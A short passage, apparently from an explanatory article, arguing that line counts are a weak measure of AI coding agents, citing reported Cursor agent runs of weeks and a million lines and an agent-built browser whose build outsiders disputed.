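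Claims based on the amount of code are weaker still, because line counts don't show whether the code works. According to The AI Report, the coding-tool company Cursor has had agents work for more than three weeks and write over a million lines on a single project. In one migration, an agent added 266,000 lines and deleted 193,000, with no human intervention between checkpoints. In January 2026, Cursor presented a web browser that its agents had written, but outsiders disputed whether the code even built.
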